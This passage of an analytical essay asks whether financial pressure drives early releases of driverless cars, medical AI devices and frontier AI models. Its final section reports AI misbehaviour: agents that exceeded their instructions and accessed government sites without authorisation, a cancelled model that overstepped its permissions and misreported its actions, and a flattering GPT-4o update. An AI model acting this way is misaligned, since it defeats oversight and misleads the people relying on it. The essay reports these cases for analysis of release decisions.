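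So the larger fleet did not close the gap sooner, and supervised miles seem to be much less useful than one would expect from their number. One reason may be that human supervisors smooth over the hard situations, as Waymo argues. Another may be that Waymo's cars carry lidar, which measures distance with lasers, as well as radar and cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. Because the companies differ in both respects, we can't tell from comparing them which matters more.

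Tesla's cars cost less than Waymo's, and Tesla could still overtake Waymo quickly if its software works in new cities without much extra preparation. Its three months without adding a city suggest that this hadn't happened by the autumn of 2026.

### Safety drivers and remote staff

All five companies used people to make up for missing nines of reliability, and how much a person adds depends on how attentive they are. Someone who catches 99% of the software's dangerous failures cuts the uncaught ones a hundredfold, which adds two nines. The safety driver in Tempe looked down for nearly a third of the trip. A person who looks away at random for a third of the time can catch at most two thirds of sudden failures, which adds about half a nine.

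If two people each independently looked away a third of the time, both would be looking away a ninth of the time, so removing the second person would triple the number of failures that nobody sees. The real increase is probably larger, because few people would stream a television show with a colleague sitting next to them. Uber's one remaining driver also had to do the recording, which one engineer told Business Insider was like looking at a phone 10% to 15% of the time.

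Uber knew that drivers' attention was a problem. It had caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine. But it checked the cameras inside the cars only occasionally, usually after someone reported a colleague. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe driver's videos before the crash. Afterward, Uber installed a system that chimed when a driver looked away for several seconds.

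Remote staff are much cheaper than a driver in every car. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and that the cars were receiving help 2% to 4% of the time. Waymo's figure in 2026 was one for every 43 cars. But remote help works only when the car detects a problem and can safely wait. In Cruise's October 2023 crash, the car had already begun to pull over with a woman underneath it when a three-second video of the crash reached the company's control room in Arizona.

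The connection can also fail. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an essay by a former NHTSA safety adviser, describes a traffic jam of 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their control centre. Remote staff therefore mainly keep delays short when the software can't handle a routine situation, and do little to reduce sudden, dangerous failures.

These arrangements also affect a developer's incentive to keep improving its software. Waymo pays its remote staff, so it saves money whenever its cars need less help. Tesla's customers pay Tesla for the software they supervise, so a failure that an alert customer catches costs the company almost nothing.

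### Money, culture, sensors and rules

Uber and Waymo both used lidar, and Uber's car detected Herzberg in time to stop, so sensors don't explain the difference between the two companies. The faults were in how Uber's software handled what the car detected, and in Uber's decision to rely on one unsupervised employee as the backup.

Local rules affect where developers test and deploy self-driving cars. After Uber's cars ran red lights in San Francisco in December 2016, California stopped its tests there, and Uber continued testing in Arizona, where officials regulated lightly. California later took Cruise's permit and closed its freeways to Waymo. Losing a permit immediately cuts off a developer's revenue, whereas the fines in these cases were trivial. But developers can avoid strict regulators by starting elsewhere, as Tesla's seven cities suggest.

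Safety culture and financial pressure are harder to separate. Cruise allows a partial comparison because it had two chief executives under the same owner, with the same equipment and rivals. Dan Ammann left at the end of 2021 after disagreeing with GM over when Cruise should sell shares to the public. Vogt replaced him, and within two months the cars were on San Francisco's streets. The timing suggests that leadership mattered, but GM chose Vogt, and the launch may have been due anyway.

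In both of the worst cases, the pressure came from someone the managers had to impress. Uber's self-driving unit was trying to avoid cancellation, and Cruise was trying to meet growth targets under GM's scrutiny. Neither was about to run out of cash. They resemble the companies in Caskey and Ozel's study that barely met their earnings forecasts.

Most of the evidence for these motives comes from unnamed former employees who spoke after a disaster. Business Insider and Mathews each interviewed several people, and their accounts agree on the main points, but by then anyone who had doubts would have remembered them vividly. The official investigators, who could demand documents, wrote about culture and conduct.

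Five cases also can't show how often financial pressure leads to an early release. Uber and Cruise are famous because their cars hurt people, so a list of famous companies will contain too many rushed launches that ended badly. Companies such as Drive.ai, Voyage and Ghost Autonomy closed or sold themselves with little public attention. If most developers that run short of money end that way, Argo is more typical than Uber. The list would also miss rushed launches that hurt nobody, and leaving those out would make early releases seem less common than they are.

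## Evidence from medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI devices it has authorised and a database of recalls, so researchers can count failures across the whole industry instead of relying on famous companies. The records don't include how much cash each company had when it released its product, so researchers can use them to test the effect of financial pressure only indirectly.

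### Accurate in development, untested elsewhere

In medicine, the last reliability gap is often a lack of evidence. A tool may work well on the scans or records its developers used without anyone knowing how well it works at other hospitals, which have different scanners, practices and patients. Suppose a tool detects 90% of people with a disease and correctly clears 90% of people without it. If half the patients in the developer's test had the disease, 90% of the tool's alarms were correct. In a clinic where one patient in 100 has the disease, only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

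Few developers find out how their tools affect patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and 12 to a published one. Only three trials measured outcomes such as deaths, serious illness or quality of life, while most of the rest measured accuracy.

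The true numbers are probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found the trials mainly through links in FDA documents, so they could have missed a trial that a university ran after a device went on sale. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, many of which also have limited evidence.

### Clearance by similarity

A company can usually sell an AI device in the United States without a clinical trial. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that most of these devices pose a moderate risk and go through a process called 510(k). The company has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. That older device may have been cleared the same way, so a long series of devices can reach the market with little clinical evidence.

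A new kind of device with low or moderate risk goes through the De Novo process. A high-risk device needs premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. The counts below come from Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, and the fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)*.

| Route | AI devices by September 2026 | Standard fee from October 2026 | Small-business fee |
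|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | 1,553 | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo | 40 | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| Premarket approval | 21 | $636,732 | $159,183 |

A trial costs far more than the fees, which are a small part of the cost of a submission. UC Davis Health (2025) is helping to run PRISM, an American trial of AI in breast screening. Its $16 million grant is more than 550 times the standard 510(k) fee.

Time matters more than fees to a company like Osier, which has a year of cash left. In the first half of 2026, 510(k) clearance took an average of 156 days and premarket approval 599 days, though a few very slow cases raised the second figure, according to MedTech Dive (2026). Osier would have about seven months of cash left after an average 510(k) clearance, but would run out long before an average premarket approval. An analyst said in MedTech Dive that approval times matter most to smaller companies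 because of their "capital runway".

Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that investors make this worse. Start-ups raise money in short cycles, and their valuations depend much more on clearance than on evidence that patients benefit. Clearance is the usual milestone in staged funding, and a company can reach it without a trial. The argument is plausible, but they didn't measure valuations or compare companies with different funding.

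### Software that advises doctors

In 2016 Congress exempted software that advises health professionals from needing the FDA's permission, if it meets four conditions. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, support a professional's decisions about care, and let that professional check the reasons for its recommendations.

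The FDA loosened its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026. The agency had expected developers to offer doctors a list of options, but it will now tolerate a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) adds that the guidance no longer strictly rules out risk scores. Software for urgent decisions may still count as a device, because a doctor in a hurry can't check its reasoning. On 7 January, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026).

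Osier can't use the exemption, because its software reads images. A rival could write software that summarizes a radiologist's notes and suggests a diagnosis, and the FDA might not regulate it. A company with little money therefore has a reason to choose the second product, regardless of which helps patients more.

### Recalls of AI devices

The best-known attempt to connect missing evidence with failures is by Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*. They matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some many times, for a total of 182 recalls. A recall can be a software correction made while the device stays in the hospital. The most common reason was a wrong diagnosis or measurement, with 109 recalls.

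About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. Early recalls could mean that companies released products too soon, or that hospitals quickly found faults that no affordable test would have revealed.

Lee and colleagues then looked for characteristics associated with recalls, adjusting for medical specialty and whether the device was cleared before 2020. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department "is not able to confirm" the study's numbers.

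A later study weakens the first association. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices. Companies had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other differences between devices, the estimated risk of recall in the first year was 4.9% for a typical device without a study and 3.7% for the same device with one, and the uncertainty around both figures was much larger than the difference. Some of the threefold gap in the raw rates must come from the kinds of device that companies tend to study.

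### Other reasons listed companies recall more

Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch faster may explain the recalls at listed companies, and they call for more research. Their data fit several other explanations at least as well.

One possible explanation for listed companies' higher odds of recall is that more of their devices include hardware. Listed companies include the big scanner makers, whose products can fail in more ways than a program can. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of standalone software. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this. Suppose 45% of listed companies' devices and 5% of private companies' devices included hardware, which are invented shares that fit the overall share of 26%. This alone would give listed companies 2.6 times the odds of recall, which is within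 the confidence interval for the whole effect.

Wider use is another possible explanation. If a fault shows up once in every thousand hospital-years, it has a 1% chance of appearing in a given year when ten hospitals use the program and a 39% chance when 500 do. The study didn't adjust for the number of units in use or the size of the company. Large companies also employ people to investigate complaints, so they may find and report faults that a start-up would miss.

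Differences in clinical validation between types of company give some support to the explanation that investors push companies to ship early. Among recalled devices, 97% of those from smaller listed companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% for established listed companies and 40% for private ones. But private companies accounted for only about 15 recalls, so the 40% figure could easily have been different.

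Whether a company is publicly listed is also a poor measure of financial pressure. A private start-up with nine months of cash and a venture investor on its board is under more pressure than Siemens. If investors' demand for quick returns were the main cause of recalls, private companies should not have such good recall records. The studies of debt and recalls in other industries are better evidence because they measured the companies' finances. A similar study of AI devices could compare the same companies before and after they raised money, or when they had debts coming due.

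### Epic's sepsis predictor

Epic Systems sells hospitals electronic health record software, along with a program that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic developed the program using data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested Epic's program on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. At the alert level the hospital used, the program missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised an alarm for 18% of all patients. About one alarm in eight was for a patient who had or would develop sepsis. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, the program gave the first a higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic's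 own documents reported 76% to 83% for the same measure.

Some of the program's remaining accuracy came from detecting that doctors already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported in 2024 that the program's accuracy on the same kind of comparison was 87% when they used data from the entire stay, but 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

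The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had offered hospitals incentives of up to $1 million for adopting its products, including its predictive algorithms. The payments could encourage a hospital to switch on Epic's sepsis program without first testing it on its own patients. In 2022 Epic changed the program's definition of when sepsis begins, made it depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, and advised hospitals to train it on their own data before use. A small company, Prenosis, got authorisation for its sepsis test through the De Novo process in 2024.

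Epic is a profitable private company controlled by its founder, with no venture investors, so it faced little pressure for quick returns. It sold a weakly tested product because hospitals bought it and no regulator stopped it.

### IBM's Watson for Oncology

IBM had much more reason to hurry. Its revenue fell for 22 quarters in a row between 2012 and 2017, and it presented Watson, which had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, as its next big business. It spent about $4 billion buying health-data companies. The MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas separately spent $62 million on a Watson project that it shelved without using it on patients, according to the university system's auditors.

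Watson for Oncology recommended cancer treatments. IBM trained it with doctors at the Memorial Sloan Kettering hospital in New York, largely on invented patients and on those doctors' preferences. In 2018 STAT reported that internal IBM presentations from the previous year described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". In one example, a lung cancer patient was already bleeding badly, and Watson suggested a drug that can cause severe bleeding. The patient was hypothetical, and STAT didn't identify anyone harmed by the advice.

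IBM was selling the product abroad by then. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite studies in which Watson agreed with local doctors on 33% of cases in Denmark and on 12% of stomach cancers in China. Disagreement isn't always error, since Chinese doctors treat stomach cancer differently from American ones, and in the same Chinese study Watson agreed with doctors on 96% of ovarian cancers. But a hospital in Beijing had no way to know in advance which kind of cancer it could trust Watson with. (Abulibdeh and colleagues also describe Watson as cleared by the FDA. That appears to be a mistake, because IBM sold it as advice for doctors.)

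IBM dropped the product around 2020 and sold most of its Watson health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners in 2022, reportedly for a little over $1 billion. This case fits a hurried launch better than Epic's does. The pressure came from IBM's need for a growth story, not from a lack of cash, since the company could have paid for any trial it wanted.

### Babylon Health

Babylon was a British start-up with a chatbot that asked patients about their symptoms and suggested what to do. In June 2018 it announced that its AI had scored 81% on questions like those in the exam for British family doctors, where the average pass mark was 72%. The Royal College of General Practitioners, which sets the exam, rejected the comparison. Later that year, Fraser, Coiera and Wong wrote in *The Lancet* that Babylon's study gave no convincing evidence that the chatbot would do better than doctors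 in any realistic situation, and that the chatbot might do much worse.

British rules let Babylon register its chatbot as a low-risk device without an independent check. A hospital doctor, David Watkins, spent several years posting examples in which the chatbot seemed to overlook signs of a heart attack or a blood clot. Babylon corrected some of these errors, and in 2020 it publicly called him a troll.

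Investors kept funding Babylon, which raised $550 million in 2019 and joined the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021 at a value of $4.2 billion. By then most of its growth came from American contracts under which it received a fixed sum for each patient and paid for that patient's care. Those contracts brought in over $1 billion in 2022, but Babylon still lost more than $200 million. It ran out of money in August 2023, and a rival, eMed, bought its British business for about £500,000.

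Babylon made its boldest claims while it needed to raise money, as the pressure theory predicts. But the company failed because of its contracts, not the chatbot's mistakes. For five years, the lack of clinical proof barely affected its ability to raise money, so its managers had little financial reason to produce any.

### A chatbot for everyone

Developers now offer much more capable chatbots directly to the public. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records and ask questions about them. OpenAI said over 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. It says the new product is not for diagnosis or treatment.

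Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of it in *Nature Medicine* the next month. Doctors wrote 60 cases, from minor complaints to emergencies, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's sex or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes. But it recommended less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary in 52% of its responses to true emergencies. For example, it told someone with a dangerous complication of diabetes to see a doctor within a day or two. OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people normally use the product. Its models have also improved a great deal since, so the 52% applies to the January release and is probably too high for what people use today.

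A better model may not be enough to close the reliability gap. Bean and colleagues (2026), also in *Nature Medicine*, gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the control group. This was partly because users left out important details. The chatbots were models from 2024, but a developer that tested only the software would have thought it was past its first nine (90% reliability) and missed how often it failed with users.

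By September 2026 the FDA had not authorised any device that uses generative AI, the kind behind these chatbots. In March it gave a device for patients, made by RecovryAI, a designation that speeds up review. In August it asked for public comments on how to evaluate such devices before and after sale (FDA, 2026). The January guidance doesn't cover software for patients. A company therefore has to wait for a standard if it wants to call its chatbot a medical device, but can sell it now if it calls it general information.

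### The Swedish mammography trial

It is possible to prove whether medical AI works, and in one case the results favoured the software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a randomised trial of 105,934 Swedish women. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas, and only the riskier images went to a second radiologist.

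| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The AI group also needed 44% less reading work from radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

The main question was whether AI would miss more cancers that were then diagnosed before the next screening. There were 12% fewer with AI, 82 against 93, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the software passed narrowly, but the trial didn't prove that it prevents these cancers. They are so rare that, by the standard formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming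 a 12% reduction. That is eleven times as many as took part in this trial, one of the largest of medical AI.

The first women joined in April 2021 and the results appeared in January 2026, four years and nine months later. At $2.5 million a month, waiting that long before selling anything would have cost Osier more than $140 million, over twice the total its investors put in.

ScreenPoint Medical didn't have to wait for the results of the Swedish trial to sell Transpara, the software being tested, because it was already on the market. The Swedish Cancer Society, the country's regional cancer centres and government research funds paid for the trial, and ScreenPoint did not. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) gives the version tested as 1.7.0. ScreenPoint had moved to a different version by the time the results came out, so someone still has to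 judge whether the evidence applies to it.

### Who pays when the seller need not

A seller that already has clearance can lose money by running a trial. Suppose Osier sells $1 million of scans a month and is considering a $16 million trial. Its managers think there is a 70% chance of a good result, which would raise sales by half, and a 30% chance of a bad one, which would end them. On average, sales would rise by $50,000 a month, so the trial would take almost 27 years to pay for itself, and the managers could decide against it even if they believe in their software.

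If the law required the trial before any sales, the company could earn money only by taking the same 70% chance. It would run the trial if it could raise the money and close if it couldn't. The drawback of the stricter rule is that some good products would never appear, and patients would wait years for the rest.

Hospitals could pay for a trial instead, but each would bear the full cost of evidence that others could use for free. Sweden avoided this problem because the regions that buy screening acted together. They had a shortage of radiologists and could save nearly half the reading work, so the trial was worth paying for whether or not it helped ScreenPoint.

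Other governments are now doing something similar. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a body financed largely by a levy on American health insurance, is funding PRISM, which will test Transpara too, according to AuntMinnie's *ScreenPoint's AI software to be tested in $16M trial*. The British government has put £11 million into a trial of nearly 700,000 women called EDITH, or about £16 a woman, according to the University of Warwick's *Warwick Professor to lead cutting-edge trial using AI*. EDITH had not begun recruiting in November 2025, according to its trial registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). All three trials are about breast screening, where a national programme or a large insurer can see the savings, and nobody has the same reason to test a program for a rare disease.

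Insurers can also pay for software that doesn't improve diagnosis. UCLA Health (2026) reports that American clinics rushed to adopt an older kind of software, computer-aided detection, in the early 2000s. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, paid extra for each mammogram read with it. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with it and 87.3% without. By then the makers had earned money on every scan for more than a decade, and a trial could only have put that income at risk.

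Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the company produces confirming data. Osier could then sell its product during the trial and avoid most of the cost of waiting, but it would lose the product if it didn't produce the data. Patients treated in the meantime would carry the risk, as they do now, but for a limited time. The FDA would also have to be willing to switch off software that hundreds of hospitals depended on, possibly because a small company had run out of money halfway through its trial.

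## Release decisions at frontier AI labs

No American agency has to approve a general-purpose AI model before it goes on sale, so frontier labs, which train the most capable models, choose their own release dates. They also spend far more than the developers of driverless cars or medical software. OpenAI expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, about four times what General Motors put into Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary, over eight years.

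### The money in late 2026

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so most of its figures come from its own filings. OpenAI is still private, and most articles about its finances repeat a few reports based on unnamed sources. The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The cash burn figure comes from The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The operating loss figure comes from the Financial Times, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026).

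Most of the remaining information comes from two Chinese articles, *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026) and *OpenAI被困在增长里* (Huxiu, 2026). The information on Anthropic's spending commitments comes from its 2 November filing, which Fortune reported on that month.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Yearly revenue at the latest rate | $50 billion in November, the same as two months earlier | $81 billion in October, up $10 billion in a month |
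| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Cash flow | About −$45 billion expected for 2026 | +$2.6 billion in the third quarter |
| Future spending, mostly on computing | $856 billion planned for 2026 to 2030 | $895 billion committed |
| Latest fundraising | About $11 billion by 6 November, towards a target of $20 billion | Nearly $120 billion in November |

The two spending totals are not quite comparable, because Anthropic's consists of commitments it has already made and OpenAI's is a plan.

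Reported figures for OpenAI's computing bill range from $600 billion, which it gave investors in February 2026, to $856 billion, which comes from a presentation it prepared in July. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, points out that the July figure also covers infrastructure, so part of the increase may be a change of definition. OpenAI also estimated earlier in the year that its computing deals would cost about $750 billion by 2030.

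Cash burn is much smaller than any of these totals because customers' payments cover some of the spending and partners finance much of the construction. Oracle, for example, has borrowed heavily to fulfil a roughly $300 billion computing contract with OpenAI. In the July presentation, OpenAI expected to burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, down from the $305 billion projected in May. *OpenAI expects to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (Dey, 2026) gives the same figure, rounded. The $45 billion is for 2026 alone and is $20 billion more than OpenAI forecast in February, so the five-year total may be out of date too.

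OpenAI has plenty of time before its money runs out. It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, which leaves about $41 billion to burn over the other nine months, or $4.6 billion a month. It had more than $100 billion of cash at the end of September, and one of Forlini's sources put the amount on its balance sheet at $130 billion. At $4.6 billion a month, that would last 22 to 28 months, about twice Osier's runway.

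If OpenAI burns $45 billion of its projected $278 billion in 2026, it will need another $233 billion to reach 2030, at least $100 billion more than it has. It therefore depends on investors who expect it to grow, and it plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Huxiu reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in December that their main measure of success until the share sale would be "time-discounted revenue", which favours work that brings in money soon. In Klein and Leffler's model, a company that discounts the future more heavily has less reason to keep a promise about quality.

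Computing contracts could very quickly bring a lab closer to running out of money. Labs have to order computers well before they need them, so they must guess their future revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in February 2026 that if Anthropic bought enough computing for $1 trillion of yearly revenue and took in only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Misjudging the timing of its growth by a single year could be enough to ruin the company.

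Ordering too little computing capacity is also expensive. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier, and the company blamed its operating loss mainly on costly short-term computing contracts. But a lab that orders too little loses some profit or customers, while one that orders too much has a fixed obligation it may be unable to pay. That lab would then need revenue from its next model by a certain date, whether or not the model was ready.

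Google pays for its models mostly with money from its other businesses. Its parent, Alphabet, made about $132 billion in profit in 2025. In February 2026, Alphabet planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year, mostly on computing. It also borrows, but delaying a single model would not threaten the company. If a shortage of cash were the main cause of early releases, Google should be the most careful of the three companies.

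### Shorter tests and a flattering chatbot

OpenAI announced GPT-4o in May 2024, one day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests into about a week and had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to get ahead of Google.

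In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4, which was released in 2023. One person who tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. The newspaper's sources attributed the shorter testing time to competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process faster.

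A shorter testing period need not mean less testing, because automated tests can run thousands of trials in an afternoon. But these tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of, so they can miss an ability that people discover only after two months of exploring a model.

The best-documented case of a premature release is a small one, an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI began sending out on 24 April 2025. The update made the model flatter people and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests before the release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but they had no score to support this because OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery, although it had discussed the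 risk for some time.

OpenAI launched the GPT‑4o update because users liked it, and began withdrawing it four days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, the update's flattery would have seriously affected 50,000 of them.

A shortage of money is a poor explanation for the release. OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round less than four weeks earlier, and an update to a product that people already use brings in little new revenue. Taking another week or two to write a test for flattery would have cost almost nothing. Commercial motives may have mattered less directly, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by whether users liked it. A model that flatters people will do well on both.

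Google also hurried that spring. It made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety report until mid-April, after TechCrunch had pointed out that it was missing. Google called the early version experimental, and a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. Still, the episode is some evidence against the idea that advertising profits make a lab patient.

In the safety rules it published in April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (Fortune, 2025). This exception depends on what competitors release, so it would apply even if OpenAI had unlimited money.

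### Models that labs held back

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of technology companies and organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. It also promised them up to $100 million of free use. Landolt and colleagues modelled this kind of head start.

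Holding Mythos back had no visible cost. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and its revenue grew by about 144% in the quarter that began that month. A wide release might have brought in more, but Anthropic seems to have been short of computing capacity, and selling a very large model to everyone would have taken capacity from existing customers. The announcement was also good publicity. The decision is evidence of restraint, but it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if holding a model back were expensive.

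OpenAI made a larger sacrifice that August, after a security incident involving its AI agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also suspected that Astra, its next major model, was dangerously good at hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company also expanded its automatic monitoring, which uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

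Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the incident probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. That is a trivial sum for OpenAI, but the monitoring continues for as long as the company trains models, and computers were scarce. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because Astra's users were straining its capacity. Computers that monitor training can't serve subscribers at the same time, so strong demand raised the opportunity cost of safety, as it did in the metal mines.

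Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model because of hacking risks. In the same month, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares. OpenAI slowed down even though it was losing far more money, and the incident it had just had may be enough to explain why.

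The slowdown was short. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did and said the model would need stronger safeguards. GPT-6 Astra was on sale by 11 September, five weeks after the initial decision. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI paused training later that month, for the second time in three months, after its agents had gone beyond their instructions and, among other things, accessed government websites without authorisation.

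On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was more persistent than GPT-6 Astra but did worse on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One measured whether it stayed within its permissions, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Blocking a launch over such tests was a change from 2025, when OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress.

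Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was also a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it looks. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks, and OpenAI had launched two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). It gave up an improvement to a new product but kept the product. The announcement also came the day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss the risks of their models, when a scandal would have been especially damaging. OpenAI may have had good safety reasons too, but a decision made under that much attention is weaker evidence of how the company behaves when few people are watching.

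### Flat revenue after the delay

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. By the end of the month, its annualized revenue was still about $50 billion, 20% below its internal target. The company had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion and the valuation it sought from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. According to Huxiu, OpenAI wrote on 30 November that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

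It is tempting to call these losses the price of caution, but several other things happened at the same time:

- Customers disliked the model that OpenAI did release. One early tester "genuinely hated" parts of it, and The Wall Street Journal's sources blamed its poor reception for at least some of the trouble.
- Rivals improved. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 only 19 days after GPT-6 Astra, at 40% of the price of its own best model. In October Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra.
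- Investors became nervous about AI in general. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, reported that some had reduced their commitments during a fall in AI shares. That was on 31 October, more than two weeks before GPT-6.2 came out.
- Anthropic sold its own shares in November, which gave investors another way to put money into AI.

The delay may still have contributed to GPT-6.2's poor sales. A successful release in October could have kept customers from trying Opus 5.5. But GPT-6.1 might have sold just as badly, or caused an expensive accident. The safety work could also have made GPT-6.2 less pleasant to use, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it did.

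If $50 billion is 20% below target, the target was $62.5 billion and the shortfall is about $1 billion a month. Even if the delay caused the whole shortfall from 1 October until GPT-6.2 came out, OpenAI lost less than $2 billion in sales, under 2% of its cash. The valuation it hoped for fell by $150 billion, equal to twelve years of the shortfall at that rate. So if executives hesitate to delay the next model, they are probably thinking more about what investors will believe than about lost sales.

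### How often released models cheat

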